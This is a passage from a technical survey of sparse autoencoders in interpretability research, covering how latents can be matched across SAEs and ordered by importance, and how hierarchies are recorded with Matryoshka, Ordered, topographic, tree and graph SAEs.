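The best strength ratio is r = cρ, which leaves an error of 1 − (cρ)². For an error of 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the latents fire in perfect proportion. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore reasonable for finding a likely counterpart, but too low to assume that one latent can replace the other.

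Li's best rule based only on the two cosines required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. It mispredicted the outcome for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Using the error at the SAE's layer instead reduced the number of mispredicted pairs to between 23 and 34.

Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In the setting with the most passes, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852. Among pairs without two cosines above 0.7, at most 11 passed in any setting. If the missing latents had split into several, the weighted sums should have recovered many more of them.

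These results come from image models and ReLU SAEs, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models. The SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 also averaged 552 active latents per image patch, far more than most of the language-model SAEs discussed here.

Comparing contributions at the SAE's layer is a practical first check for someone who wants to reuse an edit with a different SAE. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the comparison added about 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the rest of the model added 1.08 seconds. But the check can miss a failure that appears only later in the model. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the SAE's layer and 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on a new set of images.

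## Can training give the index a meaning?

Training can make a latent's number a rough guide to its importance by giving low numbers to the latents that contribute most. A numbering could also give similar latents nearby numbers, or show which more general latent each one is a special case of, but numbers are a poor way to record such relationships. The newest SAEs record special cases with explicit links between latents, which would work equally well under any numbering.

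### Sorting a finished SAE

The simplest way to make the index reflect importance requires no new training. Renumbering the latents doesn't change an SAE's output, so you can measure each latent on a sample of text and renumber them in order of the results. Peter and Søgaard compared two measures: how often a latent fires, and its mean squared activation, or energy. These can rank latents differently. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens with activation 1 has an energy of 0.1, while one that fires on 1% of tokens with activation 5 has a higher energy, 0.25, despite firing less often.

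Energy is the better guide to what you lose by deleting latents. If an SAE reconstructs its input exactly and its decoder columns have length 1, deleting some of its latents produces an average squared error of

Σ mean(zᵢ²) + 2 Σ mean(zᵢzⱼ) cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The first sum covers the deleted latents, and the second covers every pair of them. Deleting the latents with the least energy minimizes the first sum but not necessarily the second, which depends on both co-activation and angle.

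Peter and Søgaard wanted an SAE that you can shorten to its first G latents with only a gradual loss of quality, which they call progressive coding. In their TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, sorting by energy gave the lowest error at every length. The first 16,384 latents of a sorted SAE with 65,536 latents did better than an SAE trained with only 16,384. Those of a sorted SAE with 32,768 latents did better still. They suggest feature splitting as the reason, since a larger SAE may spread one feature's importance over several latents.

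### How a prefix loss breaks the symmetry

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, build an order into training. Their loss adds up the errors of several prefixes, where a prefix is the first m latents on their own:

loss = Σ cₘ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖²

Here x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, cₘ is a weight, and the sum covers a few chosen values of m. The first latent contributes to every reconstruction and the last one only to the reconstruction from the full dictionary, so swapping them can change the loss.

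Suppose four latents have perpendicular directions and energies of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and they reconstruct the input exactly. The error of a prefix is then the total energy of the latents it leaves out. With all weights set to 1, the losses are:

| Energies in index order | Full dictionary only | Prefixes of 2 and 4 | Prefixes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
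| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 7 | 20 |

An ordinary loss is the same for all 24 orders of the four latents. With prefixes of 2 and 4, the loss is lowest when the two strongest latents come first. The order within each pair makes no difference, so four orders tie for the lowest loss. Latents within one group of a real Matryoshka SAE are interchangeable for the same reason. Only the last column of the table has a single best order.

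Unlike sorting, a prefix loss also changes what the latents learn. Peter and Søgaard found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations better than sorted TopK SAEs at every prefix length, but their latents were harder to interpret. They measured interpretability by having a language model predict each latent's activations from a written description. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost.

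With fixed prefix lengths, energy formed a plateau for each group of latents. When Peter and Søgaard instead picked a random prefix length at each training step, more of the energy moved into the earliest latents and the reconstructions improved.

### Ordered SAEs

Wang and colleagues went further with their Ordered SAE, which trains on every prefix length. TopK first chooses the active latents, and the loss then averages the reconstruction error over all prefixes of the latent list. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), which applies the method to models of antibody sequences, attributes the consistent order to this design and to weights that decrease with prefix length.

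On the artificial data with 100 known directions, the Ordered SAE came much closer to the true frequency order than the other types:

| SAE | Order correlation with the truth | Average cosine with true directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.016 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.119 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.054 | 0.48 | 0.031 |
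| Ordered | 0.734 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

A correlation of 0.734 still leaves the order quite loose. A latent was typically about 21 places from its correct position in the list of 100, compared with about 41 for a random order.

The Matryoshka scores are surprisingly low. Five equal groups with the right members, arranged randomly within each group, would score about 0.96, so arbitrary order within groups can't be the main reason. The score for fixed prefixes had a standard deviation of 0.67 between runs, so its average means little.

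The training schedule may have helped the Ordered SAE too. Late latents belong to few prefixes and therefore train slowly. To compensate, Wang and colleagues froze the latents one at a time in index order while the rest kept training. In a second artificial test, apparently without freezing, the order correlation was only about 0.5 at best, and the reconstruction error was higher than a standard SAE's. The loss can therefore produce some order by itself, but the score of 0.734 probably also depends on the schedule.

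### Does the loss select the frequency order?

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that if the data come from a suitable dictionary whose features are numbered from most to least frequent, any SAE that minimises the prefix loss recovers that dictionary with its features in that order.

The proof assumes, without showing it, that the frequency order has the lowest loss. Its first step is an argument that the best SAE must reconstruct the data perfectly, which determines the directions except for their numbering. Its second step is that only one numbering preserves the frequency order, so the SAE must have that numbering.

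A prefix loss, which also penalizes the error left when only the first latents are used, may not put the most frequent feature first. Suppose each input contains one of two perpendicular features. Feature a occurs on 90% of inputs with strength 1, and feature b occurs on the other 10% with strength 5. With a first, the one-latent prefix leaves an average squared error of 0.1 × 5² = 2.5, compared with 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 with b first. Both orders reconstruct the data perfectly with two latents, so the total loss is lower with the rarer feature first. For perpendicular features, the prefix loss sorts by energy, which is a feature's squared strength averaged over all inputs.

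This problem couldn't show up in the artificial data, because every feature had the same average squared strength when active. Sorting by energy therefore gave the same order as sorting by frequency.

The proof's first step can also fail. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.9, each occurs alone on half of the inputs with strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. The true dictionary has an average error of 0 with both latents and 0.5 with only the first. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two features, it can reconstruct every input with an error of 0.05, whether or not the second latent is present. With equal weight on the two prefixes, the average loss is 0.25 for the true dictionary and 0.05 for the one with the halfway latent.

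Minimising a prefix loss can replace two specific features with a general one. This is useful for someone who wants broad features early in the list, but it means the theorem doesn't guarantee that training recovers the true features.

### How well the order holds in language models

In language models, Wang and colleagues matched latents by direction between SAEs trained from different seeds, then checked whether they came in the same order. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents per SAE, the order correlation was almost 0.8 for Ordered SAEs. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes, it was close to 0 within the first group of 128 latents, as the symmetry predicts, and around 0.5 over longer stretches of the list.

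Even at 0.8, matched latents are typically about 750 places apart in a list of 4,096. You could reasonably expect latent 50 to be more important than latent 3,000, but you couldn't find latent 50's counterpart in another SAE by looking up the same number.

Although Ordered SAEs had a more consistent order, their directions agreed less well between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs when averaged over the whole dictionary. The early latents agreed better, but the later ones agreed much worse. One likely reason is that the later latents had barely trained and so stayed near their random starting directions, which differ between seeds. In tests on Pythia-70M, Ordered SAEs that started from the same seed but trained on different text had nearly identical orders, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because the later latents had hardly moved from their starting values.

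### Similar latents as neighbours

Ordering latents by importance doesn't put similar ones together. For that, the loss has to depend on which latents are neighbours. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) describes an example from image research, topographic independent component analysis, which Hyvärinen and colleagues introduced in 2001. Ordinary independent component analysis splits data into components that vary as independently as possible. The topographic version places the components on a two-dimensional grid and allows neighbours to depend on each other. Trained on patches of natural images, it learned small striped patterns that changed smoothly across the grid. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) produced similar maps with a sparse dictionary of 400 elements.

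The penalty in *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network with Local Receptive Fields* (2010) shows how this can work:

penalty = α Σᵣ √(Σ_δ zᵣ₊δ² exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²))

For every grid position r, the inner sum adds up the squared activations of the units around it, with less weight for those further away. Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when active units share a neighbourhood. Suppose the units form a ring, each neighbourhood is a pair of adjacent units with weight 1, and α is 1. Two units with activation 1 then give a penalty of 1 + √2 + 1 = 3.41 if they are adjacent and 4 if they are not.

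Shuffling the units now changes the loss, which removes most of the symmetry. Shifting every unit by one place or reversing the ring still leaves the penalty unchanged, so a unit's number is still arbitrary, but the distance between two units on the ring is not.

This distance would mostly reflect co-activation, because the penalty doesn't include the decoder directions. Placing latents near each other reduces the penalty most when they often fire together. If two latents have nearly the same direction but never fire on the same token, placing them near each other wouldn't reduce the penalty, so a topographic SAE could leave them far apart.

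Researchers have also applied topographic training to whole networks. *TopoLM* gave the units of a language model positions on a two-dimensional layout and added a loss that encourages nearby units to respond alike. The units formed clusters that corresponded to interpretable groups of text.

Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza (2026) trained image models with a penalty on weight differences between neurons adjacent on a grid (*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*). With a strong penalty, clusters of neurons had 2.79 times as much causal effect as random sets. An SAE trained on the resulting activations used 11% fewer active latents on average, but the share of dead latents rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. The grid arranged only the network's neurons, so the SAE's own numbering remained arbitrary.

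### Why a grid runs out of room

Edge detectors suit a grid because they differ in only a few ways, such as orientation and position. Even then, a grid may not arrange every property equally well. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) reports that larger neighbourhoods made the maps of orientation and position smoother but had little effect on the map of spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are). However, that map usually had only one low-frequency region, so any change in its smoothness was hard to judge.

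Language model features differ in far more ways. Suppose that c, e₁, e₂ and so on up to e₁₀₀ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a dictionary contains c and the 100 latents

(c + eᵢ)/√2

Each of these 100 latents has a cosine of 0.71 with c and 0.5 with the others, so c is the nearest neighbour of them all. On a grid, c has only eight adjacent positions, counting diagonals, and only 80 positions within four steps. At least 20 of the 100 latents must therefore be five or more steps away. On a line, some would be at least 50 places away. The 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B allow 2,303 such neighbours, and on a grid some of them would be at least 24 steps from c.

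A grid with more dimensions would have more room, but each latent's address would need more coordinates. With enough coordinates, the address would hold much the same information as the decoder direction.

Dooms and Gauderis avoid the problem by recording importance and relatedness separately. Their bilinear autoencoders can use a prefix loss to put the latents in order of importance. To find related latents, they can also pass the code z through a narrower layer:

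z → Mz → MᵀMz

Dooms and Gauderis compress the code with a learned matrix M, in their experiments from 16,384 numbers to 2,048. Under this compression, latents that vary together tend to share space. The table MᵀM shows which latents the autoencoder mixes, and large entries in a row identify a cluster. Renumbering the latents only rearranges this table, as it does the table of cosines. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate clusters, and roughly half had some curved structure.

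In Qwen3-0.6B, the mixing layer improved the balance between sparsity and reconstruction, while the prefix loss made it worse. The prefix loss also moved the latents that are active on most inputs, about 2% of the total, to the front of the list.

### Links from child to parent

Parent-child relationships are harder to encode in the order of a list, because knowing that one latent is more general than another doesn't tell you whether they are related. A Matryoshka SAE might put latents for punctuation and for animals in its first group and a latent for commas in its second. You couldn't tell from the index numbers that the comma latent belongs under punctuation rather than animals.

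Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, therefore store each link directly. They divide the latents into levels and give every latent below the top a parent, recorded as the parent's index. A child can fire only if its parent fires:

child's activation = its usual activation if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

The index here only identifies a latent. If you renumbered all the latents and updated the stored parent numbers to match, the tree would be the same.

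This rule prevents the kind of absorption in which a latent for "short" keeps the latent for words starting with S from firing. But it doesn't guarantee that the parent and child are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues found a latent with no clear meaning that was active on about 20% of tokens, and whenever many other latents were. Joint firing alone would make it the parent of all of them. Another latent fired on times such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like its child.

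Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoder vectors to point towards the child's concept. They estimate that concept's direction by training a linear classifier on the child's activations. To encourage this alignment, they train the top level to reconstruct the input on its own, the top two levels to reconstruct it together, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

The tree also changes during training. Periodically, the method totals the reconstruction error that built up while each parent was active and assigns more children to parents with more error. If two parents have totals of 90 and 30 and there are four children to assign, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. Only children that have been dead for more than 10 million tokens move.

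On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had a larger share of candidate pairs that met both conditions than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs did. But Tree SAEs also had many dead latents, and some of their links still failed the direction test.

### When a latent has several parents

A tree allows each child only one parent, but a latent for blue squares could belong under both "blue" and "square". Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, developed an adaptive graph SAE that lets each latent have no parent, one parent or several. It considers a whole set of parents at once and accepts the set only if

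- all the parents are usually active when the child is,
- their combined contribution resembles the child's, more closely than that of any rival set, and
- the child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide.

Training then alternates between adjusting the latents to fit the graph and working out the graph again from the new latents.

In an artificial test with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two, the method recovered every parent set. An ordinary SAE also found all 24 features, which shows that finding the features doesn't by itself reveal how they are related. Tree SAE recovered the parent of only two of the eight single-parent features, and it couldn't represent pairs of parents because a tree allows each feature only one.

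On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 30,720 latents had no parent, about 18% had one, and 5% had several. Latent 7707, which has three parents, fires on references to appellants in court cases. Its parents' index numbers, 5963, 14785 and 3242, have no apparent connection to its own or to each other. These parents respond, respectively, to appeals in legal text, to words such as "appeal" in any context, and to the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where latent 7707 fired.

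Shen and colleagues then tested samples of links from each method on new text. A link passed if it predicted activity reliably, the child added something to its parents, and a language model judged from the descriptions that the relationship made sense.

| Method | Sensible meaning, one parent | Sensible meaning, several parents | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph SAE | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
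| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 69.1% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added afterwards | 30.4% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 23.3% | Not applicable | 18.8% |

The first two tests resemble the criteria that the adaptive graph SAE uses to choose its links, so it had an advantage on them. The judgments of meaning are more independent of those criteria, and its lead over the ordinary SAE on them was only about 8 percentage points for single parents and 17 for several parents.

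Tree SAE came last in this comparison, although Cao and colleagues found that it did better than the other methods they tested. The two studies used different language models and different definitions of a valid link, and in each study the researchers' own method did best. Someone choosing between the methods would need a comparison by a third group.

### A comparison of six types

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) made an independent comparison of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, though it didn't include Tree SAE or the adaptive graph SAE. They trained six types of SAE on activations from image encoders. Five of the six produce no hierarchy of their own, so the researchers built one for each by linking two latents when one usually fired wherever the other did.

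They then asked, among other things, whether children were more specific than their parents, whether children of the same parent were alike, and whether parents and children fired together in a sensible way. They judged a latent's specificity by the similarity of the images that activated it, which is only a rough substitute for human judgment.

A plain TopK SAE, trained without any encouragement to form a hierarchy, did well on the first two questions. About a third of its latents fitted into a graph where children were mostly more specific than their parents and siblings were similar. It did poorly on the third question, because parents often fired without any of their children, and when both fired, the parent tended to fire more weakly the more strongly the child fired. Grandien and colleagues call this weakening soft absorption, because the child reduces the parent's activation without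 bringing it to zero.

One Matryoshka design trains nested dictionary sizes, as in the prefix losses above. It reduced ordinary absorption, but most of its latents were general, and child latents were more specific than their parents about as often as expected by chance. The other design nests the number of active latents. It produced the only hierarchy with many latents below the second level, and its parents and children fired together more consistently.

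The sixth type, H-SAE, fixes its hierarchy in advance, with 361 general latents that have 16 children each. An index could record this arrangement exactly, with children 1 to 16 belonging to the first parent, 17 to 32 to the second, and so on. Parents and children fired together reliably because the design forces them to, but the children were usually less specific than their parents or had no clear meaning.
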